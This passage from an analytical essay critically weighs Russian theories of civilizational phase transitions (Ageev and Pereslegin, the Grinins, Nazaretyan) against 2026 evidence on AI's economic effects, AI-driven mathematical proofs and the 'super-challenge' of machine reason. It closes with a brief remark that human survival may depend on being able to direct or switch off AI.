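The crisis is supposed to end the present J-epoch, the three centuries of exponential growth behind industrial society. Ageev and colleagues believe that such epochs are short compared with the history of the species and always end in globalization followed by a social catastrophe. They argue that population, technology and knowledge have never grown exponentially over the long run and never will.

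Arithmetic supports part of this. Something that grows by 2% a year becomes about 380 times larger in 300 years and about 400 million times larger in 1,000. Neither population nor energy use can keep growing at that rate on a finite planet.

But growth can end without a collapse. Ecologists distinguish a J-shaped curve, in which a population overshoots its resources and crashes, from an S-shaped one, in which growth slows and levels off. The theory assumes a J-shaped curve but gives no growth figures for the earlier civilizations said to have followed it, and the present evidence looks more like an S. *The Future Society and the Transition to It* (Sadovnichy, Akaev, Ilyin and colleagues, 2023) notes that world population growth is already slowing, which eases overpopulation. A related chapter by Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Malkov finds that economic and technological growth also slowed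 after the record rates of the mid-twentieth century. A slowdown can still cause hardship, but it isn't the catastrophe that the J-epoch requires.

The present J-epoch also poses a problem for the theory's rule that recovery always begins with expansion into new territory. Globalization now covers the whole Earth, so Ageev and colleagues conclude that the next expansion will be into space or, less probably, onto the ocean floor. This is one of their riskier and more useful predictions, because the rule would be wrong if the world recovered from a deep crisis without settling either.

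### The cybernetic phase

Other Russian scholars also see a change of phase but expect no dark age. Grinin and Grinin (2016), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems*, divide the history of technology by three "production revolutions": the Agrarian, the Industrial and the Cybernetic. The Cybernetic Revolution began in the 1950s and 1960s with new ways of processing information and controlling complex systems. They expect its final phase to begin in medicine in the 2030s or 2040s and to produce systems that run without direct human intervention. Medicine will then converge with robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields.

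Grinin and Grinin call themselves careful optimists. They expect dramatic changes to the human body, and they expect serious dangers because laws and morals lag behind technology. Yet they see these changes as the expected result of earlier development, driven by forces that are neither mysterious nor unique.

Pereslegin and his co-authors see the industrial phase starting to fail around 1967, whereas Grinin and Grinin see a new production revolution already under way in the same decades, inside an industrial economy that still works. Computers fit the Grinins' interpretation well. Even Ageev and colleagues say that information technology brought elements of the next phase before the break of 2020, which narrows the gap between the old and new phases that their idea of a phase barrier requires.

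Like Pereslegin, Sadovnichy and colleagues, including Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev, describe a "phase transition", in their case from a late industrial to a cybernetic phase, and think that growth by expansion is reaching its limits. But they expect ageing populations, a more equal distribution of wealth and a world order in which states gradually replace confrontation with cooperation. The sanctions and wars of the 2020s give little support to this last expectation and fit Pereslegin's closed world better.

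Korotayev has since co-authored a much more dramatic forecast. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in a Russian article whose title translates as *The World Is on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity*, put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one because these dates coincide with an "evolutionary singularity", the point at which a formula for the speed of evolution goes to infinity. A period of 15 to 20 years would follow in which humanity could take different paths. The coincidence doesn't justify so high a probability, since two forecasts can agree and both be wrong. Grinin and Grinin had themselves objected that a singularity is a mathematical notion, not a social or evolutionary one.

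### Nazaretyan's accelerating crises

The psychologist Akop Nazaretyan gives the singularity a longer history and links it to violence. In *Life's Meaning as a Global Problem of Modernity* (2010), he proposes a "law of techno-humanitarian balance": the more powerful a society's technology, the better its members must restrain themselves for the society to survive. New technology makes people feel omnipotent, and they then become aggressive toward their neighbours or nature. A society that fails to develop new restraints destroys itself. Firearms, for example, made Europe's religious wars ruinous until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 set up a political system that contained such wars.

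Nazaretyan supports the law with a "bloodshed ratio", the number of violent deaths in a year divided by the population. He puts it at about 5% in Palaeolithic tribes, 0.15% in the twentieth century and 0.008% in the year 2000. The first figure can't be right, because even the highest human birth rates are only about 5% a year, so violence alone would have cancelled out every birth. The last figure covers a single fairly peaceful year, while the one before it covers a century that included two world wars. Violence may well have declined, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

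His date comes from the "Snooks–Panov Vertical". The historian Graeme Snooks calculated that each major transition in the history of life and society took a third as long as the one before. If a stage lasts *T* years, all the later stages together last

T/3 + T/9 + T/27 + … = T/2.

After a stage of 90 years, for instance, an infinite number of further stages would fit into the next 45 years. The Russian physicist Panov later derived a similar formula. He didn't know of Snooks's work, but one of his sources was a book by Nazaretyan. The calculated end point falls in the next few decades. Nazaretyan concludes that by the middle of the century civilization will either collapse or pass through a transition comparable to the origin of life.

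The formula doesn't require this conclusion. Snooks expects rapid but stable progress after the vertical, while Panov expects a plateau on which wars and even scientific progress have ended. The list of transitions has the same weakness as Pereslegin's list of crises, because the entries in both were chosen in hindsight. The intervals in the two lists also shrink at different rates. The latest interval between crises in the 2023 paper, 700 years, is 78% of the previous one, and if the intervals kept shrinking at that rate, they would reach zero in another 2,450 years.

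Nazaretyan argues that systems survive a crisis through "redundant variety", marginal elements that were useless before. For example, when early bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned them, organisms that could use oxygen already existed and took over. In this account the replacement exists at the margins before the old system fails, whereas in Pereslegin's theory an effective replacement comes much later.

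### What would separate the three theories

The order of events would be better evidence for choosing between these scholars' theories than a slowdown in growth or a crisis in the 2040s, because each mechanism implies a different order. None of the scholars expects the growth of the past three centuries to continue unchanged, and the 2040s include the end of Pereslegin's transition to a closed world, the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution and the approach to Nazaretyan's vertical.

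| What to measure | Ageev and colleagues | Grinin and Grinin | Nazaretyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and energy per person | Fall for years, before new methods can make up the loss | Hold up or rise | Fall only if restraint fails |
| Self-regulating systems | Arrive too late to prevent the fall | Take over work while older industry still runs | Spread, and give small groups more power to destroy |
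| Violent deaths | Rise after supplies run short | No general surge | Surge before supplies fail, unless new restraints come in time |

A long fall in food and energy supplies would support Pereslegin's view if it began with a breakdown in trade. It would support Nazaretyan's if it began with a small group releasing an engineered disease, since he warns that destructive technologies are becoming cheap enough for individuals to use. The spread of automated systems through medicine and industry over the next 20 years would support Grinin and Grinin's view if food and energy supplies held up.

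Pereslegin's theory is the hardest of the three to refute this way, because the transition it describes could end around 2042 or last almost two centuries. The claim that 2020 was a point of no return is easier to test. It is wrong if, in 2042, food, energy and life expectancy are all well above their 2019 levels and trade is at least as open as it was in 2019.

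## Artificial intelligence and the cognitive phase

AI has three roles in Pereslegin's theory. It is the productive base of the next phase, an attempted remedy for the present crisis, and a challenge to the whole species comparable in scale to death. Ageev and colleagues discuss the first role least, and don't explain how people would earn a living in the cognitive phase or who would own the machines. They expect AI to have "very limited success" as a remedy, and they connect the challenge it poses with the crisis of organized society, which they consider the most dangerous crisis of all.

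### Base and remedy

The first two roles seem to conflict. If AI and robots can support a whole phase of history, one would expect them to do more for an economy in trouble now.

The phase barrier makes every new livelihood arrive too late to save the old one. So today's AI could be too immature to rescue the industrial economy, while a later version could still support the society that replaces it.

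This makes the two roles consistent, but almost any evidence then fits the theory. A small economic effect from AI would mean we are still at the barrier, and a large one would mean the new phase is arriving. Here too, only the order of events can test the claim, which requires production to fall before AI can make up the loss.

The theory also has to explain how AI, as the base of the next phase, would survive the crisis that ends this one, which cuts trade routes and destroys key technologies. Ageev and colleagues don't explain this. The first farmers could plant grain without long-distance trade, whereas AI depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make, with equipment and materials from many countries. The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that imports account for 75% of the recent extra US spending on data centres, and for close to 90% of the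 spending on computers. A breakdown in trade would therefore disrupt AI early and severely.

### Limited relief in 2026

Ageev and colleagues don't give a measure of "very limited success" or say which present difficulties they mean. The phrase was fair in late 2026 with respect to US economic output.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output, so GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, GDP was about 0.6% higher. Meanwhile, private investment in everything except data centres, computers and communications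 equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

These figures measure how much people spent because of AI, not how useful it was. A data centre that nobody used would add just as much to GDP while it was being built. Productivity is a better test of the remedy, but Furman leaves it out of the simulation because the signs of a gain are "debatable and not large".

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng Difan 2026, in Chinese) cites figures from Furman that show the same average growth rate since the end of 2019. Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total over those years. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical and told Feng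 that output from a given amount of labour and equipment had fallen in 2026.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. They also find that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

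That last finding suggests a different explanation from Pereslegin's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, described this happening with electricity. Manufacturers had arranged their factories around one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electric motors made a better factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building and the work. The old factories kept producing in the meantime, so a new technology's effects can start slowly even without a barrier.

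If AI itself can do little, even the firms that have reorganized around it should gain little, but if adoption is the obstacle, a few firms should gain a lot while the national figures barely move. Furman's description in Feng's article fits the second explanation. Most firms have yet to use AI on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they have hired people to experiment with it. But perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made marked gains.

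He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year as others follow. After 20 years, output per hour would be about 22% higher than at the slower rate. That is far less than the explosive growth some people in Silicon Valley predict, but it is hard to call "very limited".

Ageev and colleagues also expect the limited success to cause a series of secondary crises. They name only one, the spread of AI itself. A collapse of the investment boom is another obvious candidate. In Furman's simulation, if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession". He warns that this is only one model. Even if the damage were several times greater, it would be an ordinary downturn rather than the end of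 a phase.

### The second super-challenge

The spread of AI matters so much in the theory because AI is a second super-challenge, alongside death. Ageev and colleagues define a super-challenge as one that faces everyone, comes only once, stands outside history, and returns in another form whenever people try to overcome it. Death fits this definition well. Medicine has brought many infections under control, for instance, so more people live long enough to develop dementia.

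According to Ageev and colleagues, the AI super-challenge first appears as unemployment and a loss of professional skill and status, including among managers, soldiers and scientists. People's sense of identity also breaks down in the digital world. Society then has to deal with thinking that is unlike ours and, at least where there are large amounts of data, stronger than ours. It also faces an irrational fear of "dead consciousness", which they believe zombie stories exploit.

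The most serious effect of AI is that humans lose their monopoly on reason. Ageev and colleagues think the sociosystem depends on this monopoly, because it assumes that reason is unique and that the species that has it is exceptional. Unlike death, which threatens our existence, AI makes us doubt that our existence has a meaning.

They expect this challenge to matter within about 20 years. But they are more interested in there now being two super-challenges, because they take this to mean there could be any number. A civilization with many super-challenges might be defined by activities that answer none of them. They call this the hypothesis of "asymptotic freedom", a term from particle physics, but give no example of such an activity.

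AI fits their definition less well than death does. It is less than a century old, and governments could in principle stop companies from building it, while nobody can abolish death. A defender could reply that even after a ban, people would still know that machines can reason, so the doubt would remain. But the super-challenge would then be an idea, which would trouble some people more than others.

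Human society also depends less on a monopoly on reason than the argument requires. Our ancestors shared Eurasia with Neanderthals until about 40,000 years ago, and Ageev and colleagues accept that a super-challenge may face several reasoning species at once. Most societies have also believed in gods, angels or spirits with minds often far greater than ours, and these beliefs gave many people a sense of meaning. The existence of a stronger mind may matter less than whether people still have something useful to do.

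The claim is therefore most convincing about work, but even there, Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the US labour market as small and somewhat mixed. Explaining such effects also doesn't require a new category of challenge, because machines have taken away skilled jobs since the start of the Industrial Revolution.

Vasily Gromov, one of the paper's six authors, later described a more specific danger in a November 2026 interview with Alexei Goncharov for the newspaper *Zavtra*. He said that a generation is growing up among machine-written texts, which may come to outnumber human ones by thousands or even millions to one. Nobody knows how this will affect children's capacity for doubt, creativity and moral choice. As a first step, Gromov proposes compulsory labels that show whether a person, a machine or both wrote a text, much as food packaging lists the ingredients. He doesn't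 want to ban language models and doesn't regard their texts as bad in themselves.

This concern is easier to study than the loss of a monopoly on reason, because researchers can compare children who read different amounts of machine text. It also departs from the order of the crisis in the phase theory, where education is the last of the four processes to fail. Gromov worries about education while management and production still work.

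These are Gromov's views, and Pereslegin may not share them. Judging by their titles, Pereslegin's own articles for *Zavtra* between August 2024 and June 2026 are mostly about war and geopolitics. None of the titles mentions AI.

### The crisis of science

In their 2023 paper, Ageev and colleagues write that AI is arriving when human thinking is already in difficulty. They argue that modern science applies the same empirical method to every subject, and that this method has reached several limits.

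They name the first after Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the philosopher and mathematician who died in 1716 and is often called the last person to have known everything. Science has since split into tens of thousands of disciplines, and hundreds of thousands of people each hold a part of it. No human mind can put the parts together, so contradictions between disciplines go unresolved. They give the example that anthropologists trace early human migrations across land that specialists in ancient glaciers say was under ice at the time.

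Ageev and colleagues accept that we could describe all knowledge as a database and that AI could order it meaningfully, which should guide further research. But they add that classifying knowledge is not the same as assembling it into a whole. A library catalogue can place studies of migration next to studies of glaciers, but somebody still has to notice that they conflict and work out which is wrong.

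Scientists sometimes combine findings from different fields without any one mind knowing all of science. In North America, archaeologists found traces of people south of the ice sheets from a time when ice still blocked the inland route from Alaska. Many now think that the first Americans came down the Pacific coast. The two groups of specialists involved only had to understand each other's evidence on this one question.

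The second limit, which Ageev and colleagues call the Hodgson limit, arises when a science is mature enough for its practitioners to try to answer every question about what exists in its field. The attempt produces paradoxes that undermine the science's own foundations. In mathematics, this happened with set theory in the late nineteenth century. Bertrand Russell's paradox, a simple example, concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, it doesn't, and if it doesn't, it does. Mathematicians responded by choosing axioms that rule out such sets. Ageev and colleagues say this saved the structure of mathematics but took it further from natural science.

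Their example from physics is the light that hot objects give off. Around 1900, classical theory implied that the energy density of this radiation at wavelength λ was

u(λ) = 8πkT / λ⁴,

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Halving the wavelength makes the result 16 times larger, so the total energy has no limit and any warm object should radiate everything it has almost at once. Max Planck removed this "ultraviolet catastrophe" by assuming that matter emits energy only in separate portions, or quanta. His assumption led to quantum mechanics, in which nobody can measure a particle's position and momentum exactly at the same time. For Ageev and colleagues, this violates the principle that everything is measurable, on which empirical science rests. They argue that the infinities later returned in quantum field theory, where physicists "swept them under the carpet".

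The history is broadly right, but it doesn't show that science destroys its foundations. Planck's assumption replaced a theory that failed with one that worked, and quantum mechanics later made lasers and computer chips possible. The procedure for removing the infinities makes physical sense because a theory can describe one scale accurately without describing all smaller ones, as Kenneth Wilson explained in the 1970s.

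The practical conclusion, that it is becoming unsafe to rely on empirical science for important political and economic decisions, is weaker still. Quantum uncertainty is negligible for everyday objects. If we know the position of a one-gram weight to a thousandth of a millimetre, the resulting uncertainty in its speed is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres per second, far too little for any instrument to detect. This gives a government no reason to distrust a drug trial or a harvest forecast. Science does have problems that matter to governments, such as biased samples and results that other researchers can't reproduce, but these come from poor practice and the remedy is better empirical work.

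### Proofs and synthesis

Ageev and colleagues also expect the limits to slow the growth of knowledge and, with it, the other social processes. In 2026, however, progress in mathematics sped up. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, during a wave of results by AI. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four.

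By proving open problems, AI has produced new knowledge, which is much more than putting existing knowledge in order. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI does not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which might seem a more mechanical task.

It is less clear whether these proofs are the synthesis that Ageev and colleagues had in mind. A proof can bring fields together, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did in the 1990s by linking elliptic curves and modular forms, which had once seemed unrelated. But a proof can also settle a famous question with the methods of a single field, and djbinder's count doesn't separate the two kinds. Even Wiles's connection lies within mathematics, whereas the Leibniz limit concerns the whole of science.

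Mathematics is also an especially favourable case, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. No proof checker can confirm that someone has correctly combined the evidence on glaciers with the evidence on migration. The mathematical results show that AI can do more than sort what humans already know, but not whether it can assemble the sciences into one picture. A better test would be whether AI can resolve a known contradiction between two disciplines and predict an observation that neither had expected.

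The same results are stronger evidence that AI ends the human monopoly on reason. If reasoning means solving hard problems by argument, humans no longer have a monopoly on it. However, a footnote in the 2023 paper defines reason as a property of a species that serves its survival. A program that proves theorems doesn't have reason in this sense. Ageev and colleagues need a further argument to keep both this definition and the claim that AI ends the monopoly.

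### The Meillassoux number and the sophiosphere

The paper's scale of complexity could have settled whether AI counts as a reasoning being, but Ageev and colleagues never give a number for AI. The scale, called the Meillassoux number and apparently named after the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, is 0 for empty space-time, 1 for dead matter, 2 for life and 3 for human reason. Fractions describe things that have some features of the next level. A crystal feeds and grows, so it scores slightly more than 1, and bees score slightly more than 2. In the paper, all evolution is a rise in this number, either in the average or in the most complex part.

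They use the scale instead to date the sophiosphere, a distant future form of humanity. Unlike the cognitive phase, which would change how people produce things, the sophiosphere would change the basis of their social bonds. Curiosity would replace fear as the basic social emotion, people would organize themselves without a hierarchy, and cognition would replace production as the main process, because production would run more or less automatically. The authors also imagine a third form beyond the sophiosphere, based on love, in which stars and star clusters take part in social life, but they admit that they can say nothing about its properties.

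The sophiosphere requires a Meillassoux number above 4. Ageev and colleagues say that the number has risen by 0.3 to 0.4 over the 5,000 years or so of civilization. They don't state where it started. If we assume that it started at exactly 3 and has risen by *r* at a steady rate, the time left until it reaches 4 is

5,000 × (1 − r) / r years.

This gives about 11,700 years for a rise of 0.3 and 7,500 years for a rise of 0.4. With a starting value of 3.2, the range drops to 5,000–8,300 years. Both results agree with the authors' statement that the change will take thousands of years. However, a steady rate is a strange assumption in a theory where evolution keeps speeding up.

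The calculation depends on an index that has no rules for which features of a society to count, how to score them, or how to compare a gain in one with a loss in another. Nobody could therefore check whether the index has risen by 0.3, 0.03 or 3 since the first cities.

The long time scale also creates problems for the rest of the theory. AI is supposed to remove the sociosystem's foundation within a couple of decades, but the form that replaces the sociosystem is thousands of years away. Ageev and colleagues expect recovery from the present crisis to come through expansion into space, and see "serious grounds" for thinking that this expansion requires a change from hierarchy to self-organization. If that change takes as long as the sophiosphere's arrival, the recovery can't come within the usual 300 to 400 years. They see early forms of self-organization today, so a partial change might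 be enough, but they don't say how much change space settlement would require.

### Extinction and the control of AI

Ageev and colleagues are confident that humanity will survive the transition. They write that the coming catastrophe won't stand out much from those of the Bronze Age, antiquity and the Middle Ages, and that it will certainly end with people regrouping into more complex structures.

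Elsewhere they say the present mass extinction could include humans only if a more effective ecosystem arose, with a Meillassoux number of 3 or more and no place for *Homo sapiens*. They don't mention AI here, but machines that mined their own materials, generated their own power and built their own successors would come close to such an ecosystem, and the cognitive phase includes AI, robots and designed ecosystems.

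Whether these machines left a place for humans would depend largely on whether people could still direct them or switch them off. Ageev and colleagues don't discuss how to control AI. They are confident because earlier catastrophes all ended in recovery, but humans faced no rival in reasoning during those crises. By their own account, death was humanity's only super-challenge before AI, so we can infer little from the earlier recoveries about how this one will end.
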